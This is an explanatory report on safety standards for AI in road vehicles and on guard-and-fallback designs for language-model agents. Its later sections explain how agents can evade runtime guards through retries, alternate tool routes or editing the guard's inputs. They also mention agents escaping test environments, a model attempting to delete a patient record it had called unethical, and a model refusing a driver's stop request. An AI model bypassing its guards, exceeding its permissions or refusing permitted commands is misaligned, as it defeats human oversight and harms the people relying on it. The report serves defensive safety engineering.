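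A hazard can matter under ISO 21448 even when ISO 26262 rates it below the lowest integrity level. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hands-free driving feature meant only for motorways. A neural network classifies whether the car is on one. If it misclassifies a parallel road as the motorway, the feature offers to steer, the driver accepts, and the car may leave its lane and hit something.

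Abbaspour and colleagues rate the possible injuries as severe, the situation as improbable, and the outcome as normally controllable by the driver. Under ISO 26262 this combination is QM, although the same hazard in a common situation would be ASIL B. ISO 21448 does not consider how rare the situation is at this stage. Developers have to assess the remaining risk if a hazard could injure somebody and the driver might not control it. The Qualcomm engineers wrote the paper because people often assume that a QM component needs no further attention.

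Even with ISO 21448, a developer who knows that the car must recognise pedestrians at dusk still has to work out how often the network may miss one, which images to train it on, and what evidence would be enough. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* that neither standard gives specific guidance on opaque models or their dependence on training data. ISO 21448 is also limited to functions that rely on sensing the surroundings, so it doesn't cover an engine controller that uses AI.

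### What ISO/PAS 8800 covers

ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification", a provisional document that takes less time to produce than a full standard. It applies to safety-related electronic systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds, and concentrates on machine learning. It isn't restricted to particular vehicle functions, whereas EASA initially excludes any function whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

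ISO/PAS 8800 applies wherever an AI element could have to meet a safety requirement, either because it performs the function or because it acts as a safety mechanism for something else. This covers usage level C in ISO/IEC TR 5469, as well as A1 and A2. ISO 26262 still applies to the vehicle as a whole and to ordinary software, including the conventional code that prepares images for a neural network.

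ISO/PAS 8800 omits detailed requirements because, according to ISO, uses of AI vary too widely and the technology changes too fast for one document to specify what would make the remaining risk acceptable. Instead, it offers principles for building an assurance argument, in effect a safety case for the AI element of a particular project. It also leaves out hazard analysis, because developers are supposed to have already done it for the vehicle.

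### A pedestrian detector from requirement to road

A pedestrian detector can illustrate how the clauses fit together. The figures here are invented, since each project has to set its own.

The requirements for a machine-learning component start from the vehicle-level analysis. Suppose that analysis concludes that a car driving itself in towns at up to 50 km/h may hit an undetected pedestrian at most once in 100 million km. If the car has to brake for a pedestrian once in 10,000 km, the pedestrian detector may miss at most one such pedestrian in 10,000.

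Clause 9 covers turning this into requirements for the AI element, and developers first have to define a miss. With a delay of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 23 metres to stop, so a pedestrian the detector hasn't reported by that distance counts as missed. Average accuracy per image is a poor guide to how often this happens. Between 50 and 23 metres away, a camera taking 20 images a second captures the same person about 39 times. A detector that overlooks people in a random 10% of images will therefore still report almost everybody in time, while one that fails on only 1% of images could be much more dangerous if those are all the images of people in wheelchairs.

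If the network cannot achieve one miss in 10,000, the developers can turn to Clause 10, which covers the choice of technologies and architectural measures. They could add radar-based emergency braking. If it stops the car for nine out of ten of the pedestrians the network misses, the network can be allowed to miss one in 1,000. They would have to measure the braking's success rate on those pedestrians, because radar may have trouble detecting them too. They could also limit the car to 30 km/h, which cuts the stopping distance to 10 metres. A person at that distance fills much more of the picture. An annex in ISO's August 2024 draft lists other measures, such as handling images unlike the training data and checking that a network's confidence scores match how often it is right.

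Clause 11 treats data as an engineered product, with its own requirements, design, safety analysis, verification and maintenance. Abbaspour and colleagues emphasise that developers should be able to trace each safety requirement to the data behind it, and back again. To support a limit of one miss in 1,000 encounters with 95% confidence, developers need about 3,000 test encounters without a miss. If the limit has to hold separately for each of the eight combinations of adult or child, day or night, and dry or wet road, they need about 24,000. A safety analysis of the dataset would look for dangerous omissions. For example, the software in Tempe could have scored well on a test set that showed people only on crosswalks.

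At one encounter per 10,000 km, collecting 24,000 encounters in ordinary traffic would take 240 million km of driving. Developers therefore have to stage many of them with dummies on a track or simulate them. Skoglund and colleagues caution that simulated data is useful only if someone has validated the whole process that generates it and compared the results with real data.

The assurance argument, in Clause 8, has to show that the detector's limit follows from the vehicle's, that the test encounters represent those on the road, and that the test results meet the detector's limit. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes this clause as covering the system's entire life cycle. Under Clause 14, the manufacturer collects field data after the car goes on sale, re-evaluates the argument, and re-approves any AI system it has modified.

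Suppose a city introduces rental scooters a year after the car's launch. The riders stand upright like pedestrians but travel at 20 km/h. The old test results are still accurate, but the test encounters no longer represent the city's roads. The manufacturer might lower the car's top speed in that city while it collects images of scooters, retrains the network and repeats the tests.

It is hard to set targets that agree with each other. For the motorway network, Abbaspour and colleagues propose at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. The same module must compute a confidence score at least five times a second. If it classifies at that rate too, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours, so the first target would allow 1,800 errors and the second only one. They also mention a possible vehicle-level target of one undesired event per million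 km. At 100 km/h, one error in ten hours is one per 1,000 km, so developers would still have to show that at most one error in 1,000 leads to an undesired event. Abbaspour and colleagues call the example a proof of concept and expect developers to tighten such numbers as test results come in.

### A battery estimator and a voice assistant

Skoglund and colleagues applied ISO/PAS 8800 to a network that estimates how full an electric car's battery is. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery. The battery can then overheat and, in extreme cases, go into thermal runaway, where it heats itself uncontrollably. They propose a conventional guard that uses voltage and temperature to block dangerous estimates. The guard falls under ISO 26262 and the network under ISO/PAS 8800. If the guard misses a failure mode that matters, some of the safety requirements still apply to the network.

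They then tested an existing network by forcing single bits of its input data to stay at 0 or 1. Faults in the voltage data caused the largest errors. With bits stuck at 0, faults in the temperature data distorted the input most but changed the estimates least, so engineers couldn't have predicted the network's sensitivity from the size of the input error. This is good evidence that the network needs a guard, but Skoglund and colleagues leave the question of whether the guard works to future research. Both the network and the guard rely on voltage and temperature readings, which could be a common cause of failure.

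In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) applied ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a general-purpose language model that turns a driver's spoken requests into driving commands. The team, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, ran the open-source system Talk2Drive with four models and 30 spoken commands. The fastest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, took 1.8 seconds on average, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 25 metres. Gemini 3 Flash Preview once took 105 seconds.

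When a driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it couldn't assist with the request. Feakins and colleagues count this as a failure of value alignment, which ISO/PAS 8800 defines as AI behaviour that fits human values and the system's intended purpose. They report that the document covers value alignment in only a few short sections. Its suggestions include adversarial testing and specifying values for the model, which in practice may mean telling the model in plain text how to behave.

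Thirty commands are enough to show that such failures happen but not how often, as Feakins and colleagues acknowledge, and newer models may be faster or refuse less. Their other objection applies to any bought-in model. ISO/PAS 8800 expects developers to manage data from collection through testing, but a carmaker that buys a general-purpose model controls neither its training data nor its training. The carmaker therefore cannot carry out much of Clause 11, so the evidence has to come from testing the model in the vehicle and from the measures around the model.

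### Towards a full standard

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026 and has abandoned two preliminary projects for revising it as another publicly available specification. On 7 October 2026 it registered two projects for full International Standards. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) is meant to define terms and concepts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) is meant to set general requirements for any AI method, and later parts can refine those requirements for particular methods such as machine learning. Both projects are at an early stage, and finished standards are probably years away.

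Work began in June 2026 on two supporting reports listed by the German standards body DIN, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026). The second could help more, because developers currently have to choose their own measures and thresholds, as in the pedestrian example.

### A safety case with no prescribed design

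UL 4600 covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. UL, a US standards organisation, first published it in 2020. The third and current edition, from March 2023, added examples for self-driving trucks.

The standard requires a safety case and leaves the design to the manufacturer. A company may use a doer/checker design, a single end-to-end network or anything else, as long as it can justify the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Koopman (2021) illustrates the structure with the claim that the system avoids pedestrians. Three smaller claims support it:

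- The vehicle detects pedestrians.
- It manoeuvres around the pedestrians it has detected.
- It stops if it can't manoeuvre around them.

Each of these needs evidence, such as tests, analysis or simulations. For claims about perception, *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that the version put to the committee's vote required at least the rates of missed objects and false detections, but didn't prescribe how to test for either.

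Most of the standard's practical help comes from long lists of prompt elements, which are topics to consider in the safety case. UL (2023) says that the lists aren't exhaustive and expects design teams to add their own. A vehicle doesn't have to cope with everything listed, but the design team must argue that each omission is safe. For example, snow may start to fall during a journey even if the manufacturer has excluded it from the operational design domain. The safety case then has to show that the vehicle can stop in its lane despite the snow, and that unexpected snow is rare enough in that location for occasional stops to be an acceptable risk.

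A list written by other people makes omissions like the closed runway in the previous section less likely, though it can't rule them out.

UL 4600 does not let a safety argument rely on a human who drives or supervises. It does not cover whether a person stays alert and can take over in time, so a developer whose safety argument depends on the driver, as Uber's did in Tempe, has to justify that part by other means.

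### A one-metre buffer as evidence

A manufacturer bases much of its first safety case on predictions about how the vehicle will behave. UL 4600 therefore requires safety performance indicators, which show whether the claims still hold once the vehicle is in use. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines an indicator as a metric, backed by evidence, and a threshold that bears on a particular claim in the safety case. Smooth cornering is worth measuring for passengers' comfort, but it is a safety performance indicator only if a safety claim depends on it.

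Koopman suggests measuring how often vehicles breach a buffer zone around pedestrians. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its cars leave pedestrians enough room, sets the buffer at one metre, and estimates that one breach in 1,000 ends in a collision. To keep these collisions below one per 10 million km, it sets a limit of one breach per 10,000 km.

A fleet of 100 cars that each drive 200 km a day covers 140,000 km a week, so it should record no more than about 14 breaches. One week it records 31. If the true rate were exactly at the threshold, the chance of 31 or more would be less than one in 10,000, so bad luck is unlikely to explain it. The manufacturer can no longer rely on the claim, even though nobody has been hurt. Collisions would have given a much later warning, because at the rate the manufacturer accepts, this fleet would have one about every 500 days. A single breach would have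 disproved a claim that the cars never pass within a metre of a pedestrian.

The engineers then have to find out which part of the argument was wrong. If the cars detected the pedestrians late, the breaches count against the claim that the vehicle detects pedestrians. If the cars detected them in time but still passed too close, the problem is in the manoeuvring. The breaches might also come from people walking up to stationary cars, in which case the manufacturer defined the indicator badly and should count only moving cars. While the engineers investigate, the manufacturer could reduce the fleet's speed wherever the breaches were most common.

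The indicator has the same weakness as guards with shared perception. A car can't record a breach involving a pedestrian it never detected, so if the detector gets worse, recorded breaches may fall. The manufacturer needs an independent check, such as people reviewing a sample of the video. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, observe that developers often don't state how an indicator contributes to safety. They propose "meta" indicators that monitor whether the original ones perform as expected. Here, a collision with no earlier rise in breaches would suggest that the buffer isn't giving the warning that the safety case assumes.

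### Evidence about the part, argument about the product

Suppose tests show that the pedestrian detector misses one person in 2,000, when the target was one in 10,000. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the AI element hasn't met its requirement. The developers have to improve it, or go back to the vehicle's safety concept and change the requirement.

Under UL 4600, the manufacturer can argue that the whole product is safe without setting a fixed target for the detector. It might run the same cars only in a business park where they need to brake for a pedestrian once in 50,000 km instead of once in 10,000. The detector could then miss five times as large a share of those pedestrians without raising the rate of collisions. The manufacturer can also count maintenance, mapping and anything else that lowers the risk. This is more flexible, but the conclusion depends on a forecast of how many pedestrians will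 be in the business park, which is harder to check than a test score.

A manufacturer can use both ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600. UL 4600 allows credit for conforming to other standards, including ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, so an assurance argument for a detector under ISO/PAS 8800 could support part of a larger UL 4600 safety case.

Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026) combine standards in a similar way in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, a paper for SAE's April congress. ISO 5083 is a technical specification for designing, verifying and validating automated driving systems. In the paper's account, UL 4600 structures the claims about the vehicle, its infrastructure and the company's processes, while ISO 5083 adds system-level principles, risk criteria and validation metrics. ISO 5083 also has an annex that applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. Together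 the documents cover the steps from a claim about the vehicle to the evidence about a network, but the manufacturer still has to supply the numbers and defend them.

### Missing targets, self-assessment and voluntary use

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already divided the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for each component. According to the paper, this isn't true of level 3 systems, which drive themselves but can ask a human to take over. ISO's answer is that hazard and risk analysis belongs to the vehicle-level standards. That is a fair description of the document's scope, but it doesn't help a developer if those standards don't provide the targets either. In the pedestrian example, the detector's requirement depended on the limit of one collision in 100 million km and on an estimate of how often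 the car meets pedestrians. If either figure is wrong, meeting the requirement proves little about the car's safety.

Critics of UL 4600 object that its checklists have no pass marks, and UL confirms that the standard sets no performance criteria or acceptable level of risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that the author of the safety case therefore decides what "safe" means. Two companies could both conform while accepting very different rates of injury.

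UL 4600 is justified in not setting a pass mark for risk. UL treats the level of risk that society should accept as a question of law and policy, which a standards committee has little authority to settle, and a pass mark for one design could be meaningless for another. The standard also strongly recommends adding up the vehicle's total risk, so that a company can't divide a large risk into many small ones that each look acceptable. But somebody still has to choose the pass mark, and it matters whether that is a regulator or the company selling the vehicle.

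The committee's current work may make safety cases easier to compare. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's notice *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced a committee meeting on 23 April 2026 to discuss proposals that included an annex with an example safety case. An example would show companies and assessors how much detail and evidence to expect, but it could also encourage companies to copy its wording without doing the underlying analysis.

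Self-assessment is another concern, because people who have spent years on a design may overlook flaws in their safety argument. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), conformance involves independent assessment as well as self-assessment. An independent assessor can catch missing topics, weak evidence and claims that don't follow. But because UL 4600 has no pass mark, the assessor can't reject a safety case just for accepting too much risk if the company has stated and justified that risk.

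UL 4600 is also voluntary. UL intends product-specific standards to refer to or require it, and a regulator or customer could do the same. Until one of them does, a company can use the prompt lists privately and never submit its safety case to an independent assessor.

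## What the patterns require and open-ended agents lack

The regulators of aircraft, factories and cars disagree about where a learned component may go, but the arrangements that contain one rest on much the same assumptions. The chip that cuts the parking-brake motor protects the car because engineers knew the hazard, could measure the speed and had a safe state available. An agent works on records, messages and programs instead of motors. Whether guards and fallbacks can contain it depends on six conditions:

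1. Engineers can list the hazards.
2. They can define unsafe actions in terms of facts that the guard can observe.
3. A fallback or safe state exists for when the guard intervenes.
4. Every action passes the guard before it takes effect.
5. The guard's error rate holds up when the component tries repeatedly.
6. The component doesn't search for gaps in the arrangement.

Two hypothetical agents show how demanding these conditions are. The first reads customers' messages for an online shop and proposes refunds. A guard written as ordinary software compares each amount with the shop's payment ledger and holds the case for a clerk if the amount is too high. The second agent has a web browser, an email account and a shell (a text interface for running programs). A manager tells it to "sort out" a project that has fallen behind.

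How to adapt safety concepts such as Simplex to controllers like these is an open question, according to *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026). For the refund agent, the standards already provide most of the answer.

### Listing the hazards

The refund agent can pay too much, pay twice, pay the wrong person, refuse a refund that is due, or reveal one customer's details to another. These hazards are few because the agent's task and tools are fixed. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the hazards of a system with a specific function follow from that function and its surroundings, and that engineers can often anticipate them by asking what an incompetent or malicious person would do in the same job. Shops have plenty of experience with both kinds of employee. A narrow purpose also removes hazards. For example, a system that gives medical advice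 has no need to ask its language model about chemical weapons.

Some hazards come from combinations of permitted actions. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that looks for dangerous interactions between parts, including parts that each work correctly. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and can list events, change them and send email. The analysis identifies who is affected, what each person values, and which behaviour would make them lose it. The user values privacy, and the other people at a meeting value prompt notice of changes.

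In an example from Doshi and colleagues, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease for the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the colleague why. The agent was permitted to read the calendar and to send the email, and only the combination did harm. Their analysis requires that notification emails contain only essential details and that every attendee receive one. They turn these requirements into rules about which data may flow into an email and which actions must follow a calendar change. With the rules in force, an automated search of a formal model found no violation in sequences of limited length. This result holds only if somebody has correctly labelled the appointment as private.

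Even a narrow agent can have a long list of candidate requirements. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, ran an automated version of STPA on a medical-records assistant and got 5,138. A language model produced them without expert review, and a sample contained duplicates and rules that made no sense for the assistant's tools, so the real number is smaller. But the tools are fixed, so an expert could finish reviewing the list.

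The analysis of the second agent can't get past the first step. "Sort out" might mean chasing suppliers, rewriting a schedule, deleting duplicate files or cancelling a contract, and who is affected depends on which the agent chooses. The engineers would have to consider every task the tools permit. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes agents already doing tasks that range from email triage to cyber espionage.

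Hong and colleagues found the same difference in a review of 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security. They looked for rules that apply to an agent across all its tasks and are precise enough to check. Five of the 25 benchmarks for domain-specific agents had such rules, compared with none of the 55 for general-purpose agents. Most of the 80 gave the agent no safety instructions, and others told it to refuse anything "unsafe" without defining the word. The review shows that specialists mostly haven't written such rules, but it doesn't prove that nobody could, because benchmarks reflect what researchers chose to test.

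Testing can't complete the list either. Bloomfield and Rushby compare two imaginary systems that each fail seriously about once in a million demands. One has 100 serious faults that each appear once in 100 million demands. The other has 100,000 that each appear once in 100 billion. After a billion demands, testers have probably seen all of the first system's faults but only 1% of the second's. Bloomfield and Rushby expect language models to resemble the second system, in which case fixing the failures testers find would barely change the rate of serious failures.

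Engineers can still list some hazards of an open-ended agent by starting from the systems and data it can access instead of the tasks it might be given. "Never delete the backups" and "never email anyone outside the company" are sensible rules for any task. Like a geofence, though, they don't prevent harm inside the boundary. The agent could send a draft list of redundancies to the whole staff without breaking either rule.

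*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) argues that a generic agent may cause harm without failing. An agent that helps a criminal find weaknesses in somebody's computers has done its task correctly. Hazard analysis usually starts from what happens when a function fails, so it has to be extended to cover what happens when the function works correctly for someone who misuses it.

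### What the guard can observe

The refund guard is simpler than a car's guard because it doesn't need to recognise anything. The ledger records payments directly, so ordinary software can look up the facts needed to apply the rule "total refunds on an order never exceed the amount paid".

The guard needs current facts. Yu and colleagues saw agents finish a simple calculation and then repeat it until they ran out of turns. Their study used four tasks and older models, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens now. But if the refund agent repeats an £80 refund and the ledger updates only overnight, the guard will approve each one. The guard therefore has to count the refunds it has already approved as well as those in the ledger.

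Hong and colleagues estimate that fixed program logic could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%) for three narrow agents, which handled customer service, voice commands in a car and medical records. Most of the 93 needed only a comparison between a proposed action and a database, such as checking that a ticket belongs to the person cancelling it. A language model wrote the medical requirements, so that part of the figure may not reflect what a hospital would ask for.

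The remaining quarter concerned tone, invented facts, the order of a conversation and matters of judgement. One rule barred the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. Hong and colleagues suggest a more precise rule that blocks compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". Software can enforce this, but a customer who writes "I want something for my trouble" will get nothing.

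### A permitted refund to the wrong person

Suppose two customers are called Anna Lee. One writes about a late parcel, but the agent finds the other's order, and the ledger shows an £80 payment for it. The agent proposes an £80 refund to the card of the customer who wrote. The amount matches the ledger, so the guard approves the refund, and the shop pays the wrong person.

The guard worked as specified, because its rule covers only the amount, not the recipient. The engineers can prevent this mistake by checking that the person asking owns the order, or by allowing refunds only to the card that paid for it. These checks wouldn't stop the real Anna Lee from falsely claiming that a parcel never arrived, because the ledger doesn't record whether it reached her. The delivery company's records might help, but they would contain errors of their own.

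This process is slow, but each new rule closes a known hole. For the second agent, the facts that determine whether an action is safe are often not recorded anywhere. A guard can read a command to delete a folder called "old", but deleting it is safe only if no colleague still needs it. An email saying "we accept your offer" may be ruinous if the manager hasn't agreed to the price.

Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a guard on a language model that rewrites text. The guard may be unable to tell whether the model is helping someone write in a second language or helping a student plagiarise, since the text and the request could be identical. They consider an accurate model of the situation next to impossible for a general-purpose tool without information about where people are using it. Another language model could guess the situation, but the guard would then depend on learned perception,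 which was the weak point of the guards for cars.

### Stopping halfway

Holding a refund for a clerk to review is a good fallback because no money has moved. The customer waits a little longer, and the clerk can ask questions that the guard can't.

Having the guard stop the software and leaving the refund to a clerk works only if the refund is a single step. If the software marks the order as refunded before sending the money, and the guard stops it in between, the records show a refund that the customer never received. When the clerk then tries to pay, the guard rejects the payment as a duplicate. Engineers can prevent this by making the two steps one transaction, so that either both happen or neither does.

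The clerks also have limited capacity. If the agent handles 10,000 cases a day and the guard holds 2% of them, the clerks get 200 cases, which is about 17 hours of work at five minutes each. If the ledger goes offline and the guard holds everything, they get more than 800 hours of work a day. A safety case that relies on the clerks has to cover such an outage.

For the second agent, stopping may be the more dangerous choice. Suppose it decides to move the project's files to a new server. It copies half of them, directs the staff to the new address and starts deleting the originals. If the guard blocks one deletion and halts the agent, the staff will be working from an incomplete copy, and some of the missing files may no longer exist. Halting an agent after it has told half the suppliers about a new deadline causes a similar problem, as would stopping the surgical robot partway through a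 cut.

Simplex requires a fallback that can recover from every state in which it might take over. Nobody can write a verified program that completes or reverses an arbitrary project, so the practical fallback is a person who has to reconstruct what the agent did. Careful planning makes recovery easier. If an agent moving data copies everything, checks the copy, changes the address and keeps the originals for a month, a person can stop it after any step without losing data. But somebody has to work out that order in advance, and the manager who said "sort it out" wanted to avoid that work.

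### Actions that nobody can undo

Software has an advantage over a surgical robot because a computer can often restore an earlier state. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context, the text it has accumulated so far, from the outside world. The system can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but what it can do about changes to the outside world depends on the action that caused them.

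Reading a file changes nothing. *Task-State Governance* (2026) calls an action compensatable if it has lasting effects that a second action can roughly make up for, as a cancellation message does for a mistaken notification. It gives deleting an account's archives and completing a financial settlement as examples of irreversible actions. Its interface marks which steps can't be undone, so that users don't trust an undo button that only partly works.

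*Parallax* (2026) proposes that the system save a copy of a file or setting before the agent overwrites or deletes it. This works for anything the system controls, but it can't recall an email or a payment, so *Parallax* recommends that a person approve such irreversible actions beforehand. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) also requires explicit authorisation for irreversible actions, and notes that undoing one agent's work can disturb what other agents have done since. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, finds that hardly any of the systems it covers can reverse an outside effect such as a payment.

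The guard has to be better when harm cannot be undone. Suppose an agent proposes something harmful once in 1,000 actions and the guard misses 5% of those, so that one action in 20,000 does harm. If staff notice and undo nine in ten of these in time, one action in 200,000 does lasting harm. If nobody can undo them, the rate stays at one in 20,000, and the guard would have to miss only 0.5% of harmful proposals to give the same protection. Bloomfield and Rushby argue more generally that recovering from failures and learning from them is a reasonable strategy only where some failures are acceptable, which excludes large-scale irreversible harm.

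The refund agent's only irreversible action is the payment, and the guard comes before it. The shop can improve on this by delaying each payment for a day, during which anybody can cancel it.

With the second agent, even deciding which actions are irreversible is hard. Deleting a folder is recoverable while a backup exists, and deleting the backup does no harm while the folder exists, but deleting both destroys the files. A guard that judges each command separately would allow both deletions, so it has to track the state, as a Simplex decision module tracks the recoverable set. Some harms cannot be undone even when a follow-up action is available. The calendar agent can send a correction, but the colleague will still know about the medical appointment.

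Requiring approval for every irreversible action would give the refund agent's clerks a manageable workload. The second agent, though, may send dozens of irreversible emails a day. Doshi and colleagues point out that frequent confirmation requests tire people, who then approve them out of habit.

### No way around the guard

The refund agent has no password to the payment system, so it can only submit a proposal, and the guard makes the payment. Partitioning can keep the two programs apart, and engineers can check the connections between them because there are so few. Engineers also need to look for other ways the agent can move money. If it can also issue gift vouchers, a guard on card refunds won't stop it.

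An agent with a shell can get the same result in many ways. The second agent can send an email with its mail tool, with a short program it writes, or through a form on a website. A guard on the mail tool checks only the first. Engineers can move the guard to the network connection, which all three have to use, but there it mostly handles encrypted traffic and addresses. It may be unable to tell a reminder from an acceptance of a contract. Moving a guard closer to the hardware makes it harder to avoid but gives it less information about what an action means.

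### Fifty attempts against a 5% guard

A rejected flight command usually becomes obsolete within a fraction of a second, but an agent may reword a rejected proposal and submit it again. Developers often want agents to retry because they get more work done that way. Many systems also generate several proposals at once and use whichever one passes.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out what this does to a guard's error rate. The paper is a September 2026 preprint, marked as a draft, that has not been through peer review, though the main proofs are short enough to check. Suppose a guard wrongly admits 5% of bad proposals, every proposal on offer is bad, and the guard's errors are independent of each other. The chance that it admits at least one in n attempts is

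1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is 0.40 for 10 attempts and 0.92 for 50. The agent needs no bad intentions for this to happen.

The result depends on the guard's errors being independent across attempts. If the guard makes the same decision about every version of a proposal, the risk stays at 5% however often the agent retries. If its errors never coincide, the risk adds up to 50% after 10 attempts and 100% after 20. The risk for reworded proposals is probably somewhere in between, but a designer can't assume it is close to 5%. To keep the total risk at 5% over 50 attempts, whatever the relationship between errors, the guard must admit no more than 0.1% of bad proposals.

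The refund guard's check on the amount rejects a £120 refund for an £80 order, whether it is the first attempt or the fiftieth. If the shop adds a language model to judge whether a customer's story is plausible, repeated attempts become a problem again, because a customer can tell fifty stories. The shop could hold the case after the first rejection, which keeps the risk at 5% per customer. This is harder with the second agent, because a different command that leads to the same harm may not look like another attempt.

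### Certifying every permitted action together

Wan and colleagues propose to fix this by changing what the guard certifies. Before the agent chooses an action, the guard calculates a set of actions that it will permit in the current state. Its error rate is the chance that the set contains *any* unsafe action, rather than the chance of misjudging a single proposal. The agent can then pick any action from the set, after any number of attempts.

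For the worst possible agent, the chance of executing an unsafe proposal provably equals the chance that the set of permitted proposals contains one. An unsafe proposal can be executed only if it is in the set, and if one is there, the worst possible agent will find and choose it. The guarantee therefore requires no evidence about the agent, and it still holds if the agent is retrained, replaced or even deliberately attacked. For a refund, the set could be "any amount up to £80, on this order, to the card that paid for it".

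The proof needs a no-bypass condition with two parts. First, the agent must be able to act on the outside world only through the set, with the fallback taking over whenever a proposal is outside it. Second, the set must not depend on unverified claims by the agent. Wan and colleagues give the example of a guard that skips its check when the agent reports high confidence, so an agent that always reports high confidence is never checked. An agent's stated intentions are no more reliable than its reported confidence. Yu and colleagues recorded a model that called deleting a patient's record unethical and then tried to run code that would delete it.

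Like the original Simplex, the method needs a working fallback, and the risks still add up over time. If the set contains an unsafe action once in 10,000 steps, the method guarantees only that the chance of an unsafe action in a 1,000-step task is at most 10%. Wan and colleagues recommend calculating the set with fixed rules, so that only the facts that go into it are uncertain. Those facts all have to be right, and if a guard relies on 13 independent facts, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 51%.

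Simplex is a special case, with one proposal at a time, a fully known state and a fixed rule for switching. The theorem covers only one guard, and Wan and colleagues say the analysis would have to be redone for several guards on separate channels. An agent with a shell, a browser and email would probably have several guards.

The larger obstacle is that the theory requires someone to specify in advance which actions are safe. If an agent may write files in the project folder and run any program there, it can write its own program and run it, so the permitted set includes nearly everything the computer can do. Engineers can shrink the set until they can certify it, perhaps to a few dozen commands on named files, but the result is much closer to the refund agent.

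### When two situations look the same

Wan and colleagues also prove a limit on any guard that has incomplete information. Take an action that is safe in one situation and unsafe in another. Let β be the chance that the guard blocks it when it is safe, and α the chance that the guard's set contains something unsafe in the other situation. Let δ measure how differently the two situations appear to the guard, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if it can always tell them apart. Then

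α + β + δ ≥ 1.

Suppose a request for a refund to a new card comes either from the customer or from a thief who has her password. If every record the guard can read is the same in both cases, δ is 0. A guard that pays 95% of genuine customers will also pay 95% of thieves, because it has the same information about both. If details such as the device and the time of day raise δ to 0.6, it will still pay at least 35% of thieves. A better algorithm can't lower that minimum without better information.

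Three options remain for a designer who won't accept that risk:

- Rule out the unsafe situation in advance, for instance by requiring a code from the customer's bank before she can reach the agent.
- Permit only actions that are safe in both situations, such as a refund to the original card.
- Use the fallback. The clerk can phone the customer, which gives the shop information that the guard didn't have.

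A shop might instead accept some fraud as a cost of business, as most do. That choice is harder to defend when the harm is a leaked medical record.

The email accepting an offer has the same problem, because the message is identical whether or not the manager has agreed. The agent could save a draft for the manager to send, which is safe either way. But if the guard applied that rule to everything it couldn't judge, the second agent would mostly produce drafts, and the manager would have to sort out the project herself.

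### Components that look for a way out

The proof behind Simplex and the theorem about certified sets both hold for any controller, including a hostile one. Their premises are less robust, because engineers usually check a partition or a ledger for accidental faults, not for gaps that a deliberate search could find. In 2026, agents left test environments that were meant to contain them. A safety case for an agent with general-purpose tools therefore can't assume that the agent won't look for gaps.

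The refund agent has little to search with, because it can only propose an amount, an order and a card. But the people who write to it can search by trying one story after another until the agent proposes what they want. This doesn't affect the guard as long as the guard reads only the shop's own records, not the conversation.

The second agent's shell and browser are good tools for finding gaps in its guard, and it may be able to edit the files that the guard reads. Its engineers need to gather evidence as security specialists do, by attacking the system with at least the same tools and skill as the agent. Hours without an incident are much weaker evidence here than for a flight controller, because the formulas for failure-free testing assume that dangerous inputs arrive at random, and an agent trying to get around its guard chooses its inputs.

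## Guards and fallbacks built around language-model agents

An agent with shell access is hard to contain, but researchers have begun to build guards and fallbacks for agents with narrower tasks. They ran most of their tests in simulations or on benchmarks.

### Rules that ordinary software enforces

The simplest design keeps the language model out of the check. Nguyen's *VerAct* considers agents that might exceed a medication limit, overspend, or skip a prerequisite step. A language model proposes each action, and a program with explicit rules decides whether to allow it. Across 28,080 episodes with four language models, the agents succeeded 80.1% of the time and broke no constraint. With guards that relied on generated code, the success rate was only 15.4%.

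Nguyen also had language models verify their own actions, and performance fell by 41%. Confusion about time accounted for 62.9% of the problems and arithmetic errors for 33.5%. Both matter for a dose limit such as "no more than 4 grams in any 24 hours", because a guard has to pick out the doses from the last 24 hours and add them up. A program with a list of times and amounts does this correctly, but a language model reading the patient's notes may not.

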